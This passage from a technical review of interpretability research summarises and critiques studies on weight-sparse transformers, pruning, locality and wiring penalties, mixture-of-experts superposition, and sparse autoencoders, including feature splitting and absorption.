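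*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) provides further evidence that components of sparse models can have specific functions. Sheng and Fu used the same kind of training on models that predict steps in short logical proofs. In a sparse model, they removed the components in the circuits for compound proofs but not in the circuits for their simpler parts. Accuracy fell on the compound proofs but stayed largely intact on the simple ones.

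### Can a single weight be interpreted?

A node or connection whose role is clear in one task may do something else in others. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore looked for rules describing when a single weight matters across ordinary text.

They set one weight to zero and found the places where the model's predictions changed most. A separate language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for these places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't:

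recovery = share of the lost accuracy that returns when the rule applies,

inverse = share that returns when it doesn't,

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

Lost accuracy here means the increase in the model's loss. Suppose zeroing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 1, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 9, inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if it had a rule that scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of all tokens.

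The researchers tested two sparse and two dense models. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new samples of text passed reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
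| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models from Drori give the best comparison because they share an architecture and training text. But individual weights in a dense model usually matter less, so it is harder to find rules for them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the gap remained when they compared weights with effects of similar size, though the dense models had few weights with large effects. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

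The evidence is fairly strong that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret, but most non-zero weights still failed the test. Some of these weights may have a clear function that the rules couldn't express. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, while the best rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. A rule that passes shows when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight computes.

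The method can also show that a unit that seems to have one function has several. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds mostly to numbers and has nine non-zero incoming weights, and the rules for these weights distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Whether the neuron represents one feature or several depends on how finely an observer divides "number".

### Removing weights after training

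Most weights in an ordinary dense network are small, so deleting them after training might give the same benefits. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training and trained again. After each round they counted interpretable units with Network Dissection, using a minimum overlap of 0.05.

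The experiment covered 2,048 units in the last group of layers. The number of interpretable units hardly changed until only about a sixth of the weights remained, then gradually fell along with accuracy. After 89% of the weights were removed, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. The threshold for calling a unit interpretable is lenient, as Gale and colleagues' criticism of such "detectors" shows, so the count could miss changes in how exclusively each unit responded to its concept.

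Pruning small weights can leave the large ones that make a unit respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a unit responds to both cats and cars because it has a weight of 0.9 from a unit for fur and a weight of 0.8 from a unit for wheels, while thousands of its other weights are near 0.01. Pruning deletes the small weights, but the unit still responds to both cats and cars.

Pruning may also leave too many connections to force a change. A unit with 2,048 inputs still has about 225 after losing 89% of them, far more than the nine that the number neuron has. Pruning also keeps the weights that dense training made large. Retraining can change those weights, but it starts with connections that suited a dense solution.

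*Concept-Monitor* (2023), a smaller study, reports a partly different result. The number of interpretable neurons in one layer rose after each round of pruning, even though the remaining weights had been reset to their random initial values. The paper suggests that removing harmful connections can expose simple concepts such as colours. These networks had not yet been retrained, so the result doesn't show that a fully trained network would have more local features.

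Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, studied whole circuits in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class, and limited the amplification by layer normalisation that had affected Drori's results. When the circuits reproduced their own models equally well, they used 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the pruned ones.

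After 70% pruning, the circuits contained about a third as many weights as in the unpruned model, and after 90%, about a ninth. But pruning had removed weights throughout the model, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights was no smaller. Any comparison that counts edges has the same problem, including Gao and colleagues'. Zhang also fine-tuned a dense model without pruning it, which made individual neurons less specific to a class. Without such a control, researchers could mistake an effect of retraining for an effect of pruning.

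Zhang suggests that a network trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around having few connections, whereas pruning removes weights after training has organised the computation. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start. Zhang also cites *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), in which Yan, Huang and colleagues found smaller circuits by rewriting dense weights as sparse factors, which creates new units instead of keeping the old ones.

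### From sparse models back to dense ones

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to use. Current chips are designed to process whole blocks of numbers at once, so zeros at scattered positions do little to speed them up. The researchers also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect this method to produce a model as capable as the best dense ones.

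Another option, which takes less compute, is to adapt a dense model so that a particular behaviour depends on fewer connections. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) removed the least important connections between attention heads and MLP layers, a few at a time. After each cut, it trained a small set of additional weights to restore the model's original outputs, and it undid the cut if accuracy on the task or on other text fell too far.

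A procedure that adapts a model by training additional weights gave smaller circuits than the best published search of an unchanged model in 30 of 32 cases, across four tasks and eight models. On average they were 8.1 times smaller. When the additional weights were not trained, the circuits were larger in 29 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the model. But each MLP layer counts as a single node, however many neurons it uses, so the result doesn't show that features inside the layer became more local. The circuits also describe the adapted model, and although they predict the original model's outputs fairly well, the original may compute them differently.

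Gao and colleagues tried to explain an unchanged dense model by training a sparse one alongside it. They connected the two with *bridges*, learned maps that translate activity from one model to the other before each attention and MLP layer. Training required good predictions even when the computation started in either model and switched to the other at any one of these points.

They then changed one channel at a time in the sparse model and used a bridge to transfer each change to the dense model. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Changing a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

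These two hand-picked examples are only early evidence that the models use related features, and they don't show that the models use the same circuits. Other comparisons can be misleading. When Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important attention heads in a dense model and in a sparse one, the lists overlapped heavily, but much of the overlap disappeared when they broke ties between equally important heads at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to chance.

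Even if the bridge is accurate, a feature that is local in the sparse model may be distributed in the dense model. The bridge converts a change in one sparse channel into a change along a direction in the dense model, which can involve all of the dense model's channels.

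## Training experiments that penalise groups of units or long connections

The sparse training that Gao and colleagues used treats every connection alike, whichever units it joins. To keep a function in one region of a network, researchers have tried penalties that depend on where a weight is. One is a group penalty, which applies to groups of units, and another is a penalty that is larger for long connections than for short ones. Both can confine a function to part of a network, but they do much less to simplify the representation inside that part.

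### How a group penalty empties whole groups

Like the grouping term in Cox and Rogers's decoder, a group penalty on a network's weights adds up the L2 norms of the groups:

λ Σ_g ‖w_g‖₂,

where w_g lists the weights in group g and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a network has two groups of two weights. The task alone would set group A to (2.4, 0.7) and group B to (0.6, 0.8), and the task loss is half the squared distance from these values. The groups have L2 norms of 2.5 and 1. A penalty with λ = 1 shortens each group's vector by 1, stopping at zero, so A becomes (1.44, 0.42) and B becomes (0, 0).

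Both of B's weights become zero because the penalty grows by λ per unit of distance from zero in every direction. Moving B away from zero reduces the task loss at a rate of at most 1, the length of (0.6, 0.8), which is too little to offset the penalty. A keeps both its weights in the same proportion, so its participation ratio stays at about 1.17. An L1 penalty of the same strength would also set B to zero, but it would change A to (1.4, 0).

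### The locality dial

*Localist LLMs: A Mathematical Framework for Dynamic Locality Control* (Diederich, 2025) applies group penalties to attention in language models. Diederich divides the input into blocks, which might correspond to entities, relations or references to time. For each attention head and each block, he penalises the norms of the weights that produce queries and keys. He calls the penalty strength a "locality dial", which ranges between localist and distributed models.

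The aim is for each head to attend to a single block. According to his theorem, this happens if every penalty is at least

(C′/τ) e^(−δ/τ).

The temperature τ divides the scores for how well queries match keys, so a low temperature sharpens attention. The margin δ is the smallest assumed gap between how well a query matches keys in the right block and how well it matches keys in any other. C′ depends on the size and spread of the block and on how strongly the loss responds to attention. The proof relies on the same rule that emptied group B. If the margin is large, the wrong blocks receive little attention, so their weights barely affect the loss and even a weak penalty can hold those weights at zero.

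A follow-up, *AILA First Experiments with Localist Language Models* (Diederich, 2025), replaces C′ with measurable quantities:

threshold = 2LRσ√n / (τ(1 − ρ)) × e^(−δ/τ),

where n is the number of positions in the block. The formula assumes that the loss changes no faster than a rate L, that input vectors have a length of at most R and a standard deviation within each block of at most σ, and that the correlation between blocks is at most ρ, which is below 1. It also assumes that the margin holds for every query.

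The result depends mostly on that last assumption. For the localist mode, Diederich suggests δ = 2 and τ = 0.1. With or without a penalty, a key in the right block then gets at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as much attention as any key in a wrong one. The threshold falls to about 0.00000002 × C′. A very strong penalty could even have the opposite of the intended effect. If it set all of a head's query and key weights to zero, every key would match equally well and the head would attend equally to everything. The margin assumption rules out this case, which the penalty alone would allow.

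It is also unclear how the penalty separates one block of positions from another. Diederich applies it to the rows of the query and key matrices "corresponding to positions" in a block, but in a standard transformer each row corresponds to an input channel, and all positions share the same matrices.

### Five settings of the dial

Diederich tested the dial on Wikipedia text with a two-layer transformer of about 23 million parameters. The blocks were runs of five consecutive positions. He measured how concentrated attention was by its entropy, −Σ a log₂ a, where a is the share of attention each position receives. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of positions attended to.

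| Dial setting | Attention entropy (bits) | Effective positions | Next-word accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (localist) | 5.36 | 41 | 79.4% | 8.51 |
| 0.8 | 7.01 | 129 | 76.6% | 9.81 |
| 0.6 | 7.14 | 141 | 84.7% | 4.65 |
| 0.4 | 7.17 | 144 | 84.9% | 4.67 |
| 0.0 (distributed) | 7.18 | 145 | 84.1% | 4.66 |

The highest penalty setting concentrated attention, but not on one block. Attention confined to five positions has an entropy of at most 2.32 bits, and the measured value was 5.36. Diederich recommends the setting of 0.6 as the best compromise, but its attention was almost as spread out as the unpenalised model's. It was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than that model, while the standard deviations across three training runs were 0.4 and 0.7.

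The performance figures are hard to believe. Khan and Stavness's recurrent models had perplexities between 67 and 70 on a collection of Wikipedia text, so a value below 5 is remarkable for a small two-layer model. One possible explanation is that the model could see some of the words it was supposed to predict. The entropy figures, which Diederich computed on samples of 200 tokens, also suggest this. If each token could attend only to itself and earlier tokens in the sample, the average entropy couldn't exceed 6.2 bits, yet four of the five models were above 7.

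Training also stopped once perplexity on validation text fell below 10. The two most localist models finished just under that level, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. Diederich trained a separate model for each of the five settings, although he describes the dial as adjustable without retraining. The penalty is part of the training loss, so changing it after training has no effect, though users can still change the temperature.

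### Localising the later layers

In *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (Diederich, 2025), the penalty varies from layer to layer. Diederich fine-tuned GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters, 12 layers) on a book he had written. He replaced the earlier penalty on groups of weights with one on attention between distant blocks of tokens. To calculate it, he multiplied each share of attention by the distance between the two tokens' blocks and added up the results. A new block began where neighbouring tokens had dissimilar embeddings, and each block contained two to ten tokens.

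With the layers numbered from 0 to 11, the penalty in layer ℓ had strength

λ(ℓ) = (ℓ/11)^β.

A larger β leaves more of the early layers almost unpenalised. With β = 5, the penalty strength is 0.02 in layer 5, 0.62 in layer 10 and 1 in layer 11. The table shows averages over five training runs. The block score measures how closely attention follows the blocks.

| Penalty | Perplexity | Attention entropy (bits) | Block score |
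|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 2.42 | 0.119 |
| Equal in all layers | 9.27 | 2.31 | 0.509 |
| β = 1 | 8.30 | 2.50 | 0.432 |
| β = 3 | 7.96 | 2.47 | 0.363 |
| β = 5 | 7.87 | 2.43 | 0.194 |

The steepest schedule raised perplexity by only 4%, which Diederich presents as interpretability with almost no loss in performance. But it also changed attention least. Entropy was no lower than without a penalty, and the block score rose only slightly. In a sentence he analysed layer by layer, the score was 0.62 in the first layer, where there was no penalty, and 0.31 in the last, where the penalty was strongest. He notes that scores vary a lot between sentences and that nobody has yet tested whether these attention patterns help people understand the model.

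The choice of blocks mattered more than the schedule. With fixed blocks of five tokens, perplexity rose to about 49.5.

All three papers are preprints by a single author, who tested only small models and has patents pending on the method. Given the problems with the first set of experiments, the results need independent replication.

### Few positions or few units?

Even perfectly concentrated attention wouldn't show that features are in few units, because attention weights apply to positions in the text. If a head puts all its attention on the word "kitten", the entropy is zero, but the head may copy a vector in which 64 units each carry part of the meaning. Conversely, the bracket-counting head in Gao and colleagues' model spread its attention almost equally over all the tokens so far, which gave nearly the maximum entropy, but it wrote its result to a single channel.

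Penalising query and key weights for groups of *channels* would address the question about units more directly. It could stop a head from using most of a layer to compute its attention pattern. But the code within the remaining channels would stay as spread out as before, as it did within group A.

### Penalising long connections

A wiring cost doesn't require anyone to define groups in advance. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every neuron a position in space and added to the loss a multiple of

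Σ d|w|,  d = A × (horizontal distance) + y,

where w is the weight of a connection, d its length and y the vertical distance between layers. With A = 0, every connection between layers costs the same and the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty. With A = 2 and y = 0.5, a connection to a neuron directly above costs 0.5 per unit of weight, and one that also covers a horizontal distance of 0.25 costs 1.

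Adjusting the weights can weaken a long connection but can't move a neuron. The method, called brain-inspired modular training, therefore also swaps the positions of two neurons in the same layer whenever this lowers the penalty. Each neuron keeps its connections, so the swap doesn't change the function the network computes.

The length part of this penalty encourages a feature to sit in neighbouring neurons, but not in fewer of them. It penalises each unit of weight at nearly the same rate whether ten adjacent neurons share the feature or a single neuron in the same place holds it. If a feature ends up in one neuron, the L1 part may be responsible, so the comparison with plain L1 is important.

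Liu and colleagues made that comparison on a small problem with two outputs, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. Plain L1 training gave a fairly sparse network without modules. Adding the length cost and the swaps gave two parallel modules and a lower test loss than L1 alone, though slightly higher than with no penalty. The length cost also gave a better trade-off between test loss and the number of weights kept after pruning. This is reasonable evidence that penalising length helps modules form, but the researchers judged modularity by eye and used a single problem. On the other tasks, they compared the full method's performance only with that of unpenalised training. On handwritten digits, for example, accuracy was 98.0% with the full method and 98.5% without penalties.

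Some of the resulting codes were local. A network that had to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃² ended up with only three active neurons in one hidden layer, one for each square. The code was not local in a network that learned addition modulo 59 (in which 58 + 3 gives 2). That network formed three modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters, but losing one voter usually doesn't change the result of a majority vote. The modules seem to produce the answer jointly, so an explanation based on only one module would fail even though each has a clear location.

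Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a small transformer that had to infer a hidden number w from one example of y = wx and use it on a new x. Several neurons in the last block correlated with w, but none determined it alone. Pairs of neurons encoded it non-linearly. The penalty on long connections made the relevant neurons easy to identify but left the feature distributed between them. All these networks were small enough to train on a laptop in at most two hours, and they don't know whether the method works at larger scales.

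Neuroscientists use similar penalties to study why brains are structured as they are. Achterberg and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, trained recurrent networks whose units had positions in three-dimensional space. The networks became modular, and units with similar functions ended up near one another, but individual units had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to combinations of task variables. A penalty on long connections can therefore localise functions in space while leaving individual units hard to label.

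The geometry itself can matter. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, only spatially embedded networks predicted brain activity measured with fMRI, and this depended on placing the regions where they are in a real brain. The networks developed this geometry early and partly lost it as they learned the task. These results are evidence about large-scale organisation and do not show what single units represent.

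### Modular wiring without specialised modules

A network can be wired in modules without each module specialising in its own task. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built recurrent networks from two modules of 25 neurons. Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit. To solve the task, each module had to recognise its own digit and determine whether the other was odd or even, so it needed only one bit of information from the other module.

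The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed. For two equal modules with dense internal connections, a standard measure of structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which runs from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two separate ones. With p = 0.1, about 62 of the 625 possible connections from one module to the other remain, and Q is 0.41. Researchers would usually call such a network very modular. Yet the modules were only weakly specialised when Q was above 0.4, and specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum.

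Three different tests gave this result, so it is unlikely to come from a flaw in one of them. Béna and Goodman trained probes to read each digit from each module, silenced one module at a time, and measured how a module's activity changed when one digit stayed fixed and the other varied. The likely explanation is that 62 connections can carry far more than one bit, and nothing in the task discourages a module from learning more about the other digit than it needs.

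Specialisation depended on resources and data as well as wiring. It was stronger when the modules had few neurons or few connections between them, and it disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, because each digit then gives much information about the other. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if a single module was too small to recognise both. Specialisation also changed from one time step to the next as information passed between the modules.

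These are toy networks, and the researchers fixed the wiring instead of letting a penalty produce it. But one counterexample is enough to show that modular wiring doesn't guarantee specialised function. A penalty on groups of units or long connections that produced the same wiring could still leave both modules handling both digits.

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization in recurrent neural networks* takes a more direct approach by penalising the mutual information between two groups of units, which measures how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. In a working-memory task with two independent channels, networks trained without this penalty developed mixed selectivity, although the task was easy to divide. With the penalty, the two groups took on different functions, and their wiring separated later. This order suggests that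 modular wiring can result from specialisation rather than cause it. However, the experimenters chose the two groups in advance, and the tasks needed little cooperation between them.

### Switching on a few groups per input

Mixture-of-experts models, which include many current language models, limit the number of active groups by architecture rather than by a penalty. They divide a layer into groups of units called experts. For each input, a small component called a router scores the experts, and only the k highest-scoring ones run. Features handled by different experts can't interfere with each other inside an expert, so there should be less superposition.

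In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) used the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues to test how dividing hidden units into experts affects the number of features stored per unit. Each network received 100 equally important features and had 20 hidden units, which formed either one dense layer or 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense layer stored the most features per unit. As the number of experts rose, features per unit fell towards about one.

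The dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of feature rarity, though the gap narrowed with more experts. This comparison somewhat favours the dense network, which used all 20 units on every input, while the others used only four or five.

Chaudhari and colleagues describe the features in their experts as more "monosemantic", by which they mean that the features interfere less with each other. They explicitly don't require features to line up with units. An expert's code could therefore be free of superposition and still use every unit for every feature, like the dense code for kittens. This can't happen in the network with 20 experts, because each expert has only one unit and there is nothing to rotate.

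A feature can also be spread across many experts even when interference within each expert is low. Chaudhari and colleagues show that a network could avoid superposition completely with a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 20 features, exactly two of them active at a time, this takes 190 experts with two units each. Each unit could have a single meaning, but every feature would appear in 19 experts. Removing one expert would affect only one of the feature's combinations, much as in the code that gave each coloured shape its own unit.

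Trained experts separated features less cleanly than this. In 100 networks, each with 100 features and ten experts of ten units, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of superposition, and 387 had exactly one. An expert with exactly one such feature handled 67% of the inputs that contained only that feature, compared with about 10% of all inputs. When the researchers set the router's initial weights to assign features to experts, the 67% rose to 100%, but 335 experts still had no feature free of superposition. Real mixture-of-experts models have attention, many layers and unknown features, so it is uncertain how far these numbers apply to them.

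More recent work suggests that competition for inputs does more to make groups of neurons specialise than separating their connections. In *sparse competition*, groups of neurons in an ordinary network compete during training, and only a few groups receive each input. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that this method kept accuracy close to that of normal training and produced groups whose activity correlated with particular classes. Forcing the weights into separate clusters lowered accuracy and didn't give the groups meaningful roles. The correlation shows that the groups specialised, but a group that responds mainly to cats may still represent fur, ears and whiskers as overlapping patterns over all its neurons.

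## Sparse dictionaries fitted after training

Researchers can fit a sparse description to the activity of a trained network without changing the network. This avoids training a new one with a sparsity penalty, which takes a lot of compute and produces a different network from the one people use. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A feature that involves hundreds of units may then appear as a single active entry.

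### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher first runs the network on a large amount of text and records the activity x at one place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. The autoencoder processes each recorded vector in two steps. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, and with a ReLU as the non-linearity, these are

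f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder W_enc measures how well x matches each dictionary entry, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. This gives f, which has one number per entry. Each column of the decoder W_dec is the direction of one entry, with one weight for every unit in the layer. The decoder scales the directions of the active entries by their values in f and adds them up to rebuild x. Training minimises

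‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty on the entries.

The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has units, since the layer may hold more features than units. Leask and colleagues fitted eight dictionaries to the 768 channels of one residual-stream layer in GPT-2 Small. The smallest had 768 entries and the largest 98,304, but an average of only 35 to 44 entries were active per token. People or language models interpret the entries only after training, by reading the texts on which each one is active and writing a description.

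To check what the reconstruction x̂ leaves out, researchers substitute it for the layer's activity and run the rest of the network. Setting the activity to zero instead increases the model's loss. The smallest dictionary's reconstruction avoided 91.5% of that increase, and the largest's avoided 98.0%. The remaining 2% may still matter because zeroing a layer raises the loss so much. If zeroing raised the loss by 5, for example, the largest dictionary's reconstruction would raise it by 0.1.

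### One entry, many units

The dense code from the first section shows what such a dictionary does and doesn't change. In this example, the dictionary has four entries, whose directions are the four dense patterns. The encoder uses the same patterns, and the biases are zero.

| Concept | Activity of the units | Activity of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| kitten | ½ ½ ½ ½ | 1 0 0 0 |
| adult cat | ½ −½ ½ −½ | 0 1 0 0 |
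| puppy | ½ ½ −½ −½ | 0 0 1 0 |
| adult dog | ½ −½ −½ ½ | 0 0 0 1 |

The entries form a local code and rebuild the activity exactly. For "kitten", the participation ratio is 1 over entries and 4 over units. The dictionary doesn't change the network, so silencing a single unit still weakens every concept. To delete the kitten entry, an experimenter has to subtract ½ from each of the four units.

In this example, the dictionary only undoes a rotation. The same procedure works for superposition, as in the triangle code, where three dictionary entries can describe two units as long as only one feature is active at a time.

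The loss does not encourage an entry to involve few units. The penalty applies to f, so it limits how many entries are active, but each column of W_dec can have a non-zero weight for every unit. An entry fitted to GPT-2 Small can therefore have a single clear meaning and a direction with non-zero weights on all 768 channels.

### Comparing entries with neurons

If dictionary entries match the network's features better than neurons do, the entries should be easier for people to understand. In an early test, Bricken and colleagues (2023) compared 162 features, some from neurons and some from a dictionary. One of the researchers scored how interpretable each feature was, using examples from its whole range of activity to avoid the bias of looking only at the strongest responses. The dictionary entries were substantially easier to interpret than the neurons.

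In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on the image classifier ResNet-50. They recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed 15,720 responses from the 393 who passed the practice and attention checks. Each participant judged either neurons or dictionary entries in 40 trials. Each trial showed nine photographs that strongly activated the neuron or entry beside nine that weakly activated it. The participant then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the strong set, so random guessing would be right half the time.

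The researchers built the dictionary with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than a sparse autoencoder. This method tends to give sparse results even without the sparseness constraints that Hoyer added to it. For each of 80 neurons, they applied it to the layer's activity on the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most. From the resulting directions, they kept the one that was most often the most active.

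Participants were significantly more accurate with dictionary entries than with neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. In the second experiment, the researchers checked for a shortcut. If the strong set shows fish and the weak set shows monkeys, a participant can succeed by choosing the photograph without a monkey. When the researchers matched the kinds of object in the two sets as closely as they could, accuracy on neurons in the deepest block of layers dropped sharply. However, the overall advantage of entries didn't differ significantly between the first and second experiments.

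This is good evidence that the photographs for an entry look more alike than those for a neuron. Colin and colleagues call this visual coherence rather than interpretability, since people can group images correctly without knowing what they have in common. The comparison also favoured the dictionary, because the researchers chose one direction from several but took each neuron as it was. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

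Colin and colleagues also found that removing an entry generally lowered the classifier's score for an image more than removing a neuron, especially in deep layers. This shows that the classifier depends on these directions, but some of the difference is expected because removing an entry can change many neurons at once, and the researchers had chosen directions that were strongly active.

The gap may be smaller in language models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title, where "key-value memories" means the MLP layers. Arora and colleagues also found that, for verb agreement, a circuit of hidden neurons was about as small as one made of sparse-autoencoder features. An advantage over neurons in one network therefore doesn't show that dictionaries are always the better description.

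### What an L1 penalty does to strengths

The L1 penalty distorts the values of f even when the directions are right, because it subtracts a fixed amount from each value, stopping at zero. For a single feature along a dictionary entry of length 1, that amount is λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature at strength 1 gets a value of 0.8, one at 0.3 gets 0.1, and one at 0.2 or below gets 0.

Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each decoder direction at 1, so that the autoencoder couldn't lower the penalty just by shrinking f and enlarging the decoder's weights.

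Newer designs avoid the shrinkage by limiting the number of active entries directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values for every input and sets the others to zero. With k = 32, an input with 40 features loses at least eight of them, while one with ten features gets 22 more entries than it needs. BatchTopK instead limits the average number of active entries over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU gives each entry its own learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. However, the researcher can't set the number of active entries in advance and has to find a suitable penalty by trial and error.

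### Splitting and combining features

Without the shrinkage, training still favours using few entries, and this affects what the entries mean. Bricken and colleagues found an entry for text in base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three entries, for letters, digits and encoded text. Such *feature splitting* can be harmless, because each narrower entry may still have a clear meaning.

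Splitting can also replace general features with features for specific combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes, as Olah did for units. A dictionary with six entries, for three colours and three shapes, needs two active entries to represent each coloured shape, while a dictionary with an entry for each of the nine combinations needs only one.

The L1 penalty is also lower with the second dictionary. If "blue" and "square" each have strength 1 and lie at right angles, their sum has length √2. The penalty is then 1 + 1 = 2 for two separate entries, but about 1.41 for a single "blue square" entry. Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activity, but the larger one spreads "blue" over three entries. In this case, the sparsity penalty has made "blue" less local, even though each entry is easy to describe.

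A related problem arises when one feature always implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained small autoencoders on four artificial features whose directions were at right angles to each other. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. The researchers then made feature 1 (present in 5% of inputs) occur only with feature 0 (present in 25%). The entry for feature 0 stopped responding whenever feature 1 was present, and the entry for feature 1 took on the directions of both. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

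As with the blue square, when both features are present, the penalty is 2 with two separate entries and 1.41 with the combined entry, and accuracy is the same. The entry for feature 0 now responds in 20 of the 25 cases where it should, so its recall is 80%, although its precision is still 100%. Adding more entries can make the entry for a general feature less reliable. If four such specific features, never present together, each had its own combined entry, recall would fall to 20%.

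Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. One dictionary had an entry that seemed to represent "starts with S" and identified such words with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on the word "short", although a linear probe could detect the first letter and the model could spell the word. An entry for "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main entry's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

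To check that the model used this contribution, they deleted the "short" entry, which strongly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. When they first removed the part of the entry along the probe's direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect. This is strong evidence for absorption in that case, because it shows that the effect came from the part along the probe's direction.

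Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from an open collection. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, and it also occurred in TopK autoencoders. Their measure is conservative, since it counts a case only if none of the main entries activate and one other entry has a much larger effect than the rest. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention has already moved the letter information to another token. First letters are a narrow test, but many features of text form similar hierarchies. They suggest that group penalties or other forms of structured sparsity might help, because these can account for such relations.

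### No single correct dictionary

If dictionary entries were the network's own basic parts, larger dictionaries would eventually converge on one complete set. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving entries between dictionaries of different sizes, a method they call *stitching*. They treated an entry in the larger dictionary as new if its cosine similarity with every entry in the smaller one was below 0.7.

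Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary for GPT-2, 657 were new in this sense. Adding new entries to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller one had missed information. For example, the larger dictionary had an entry for "make sure" with no similar entry in the smaller one. When this entry was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 above its usual level, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

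Other entries in the larger dictionary overlapped with entries in the smaller one. Adding these to the smaller dictionary made reconstructions worse, because it then represented the same information twice, but replacing the similar old entries with them improved reconstruction on average. Some resembled several old entries, as a "blue square" entry would resemble both "blue" and "square".

A second sparse autoencoder, fitted to the directions of 49,152 entries from a large dictionary, represented each direction as a combination of, on average, four out of 2,304 more basic entries. For example, an entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the matching original entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

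These tests show that a larger dictionary isn't just a more complete version of a smaller one. They are weaker evidence that the smaller parts are the real features. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and one with a different size or sparsity might break "Einstein" down differently. A network could also use "Einstein" as a single feature while storing it near "scientist" and "German". Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set of features exists, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

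The number of entries that represent a feature depends partly on the dictionary. The feature "blue" takes one entry in a small dictionary and three in a larger one, even though the network's activity is the same.

### Entries from untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its dictionary entries shouldn't reveal learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such networks as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They fitted TopK autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions of the same models with random weights.

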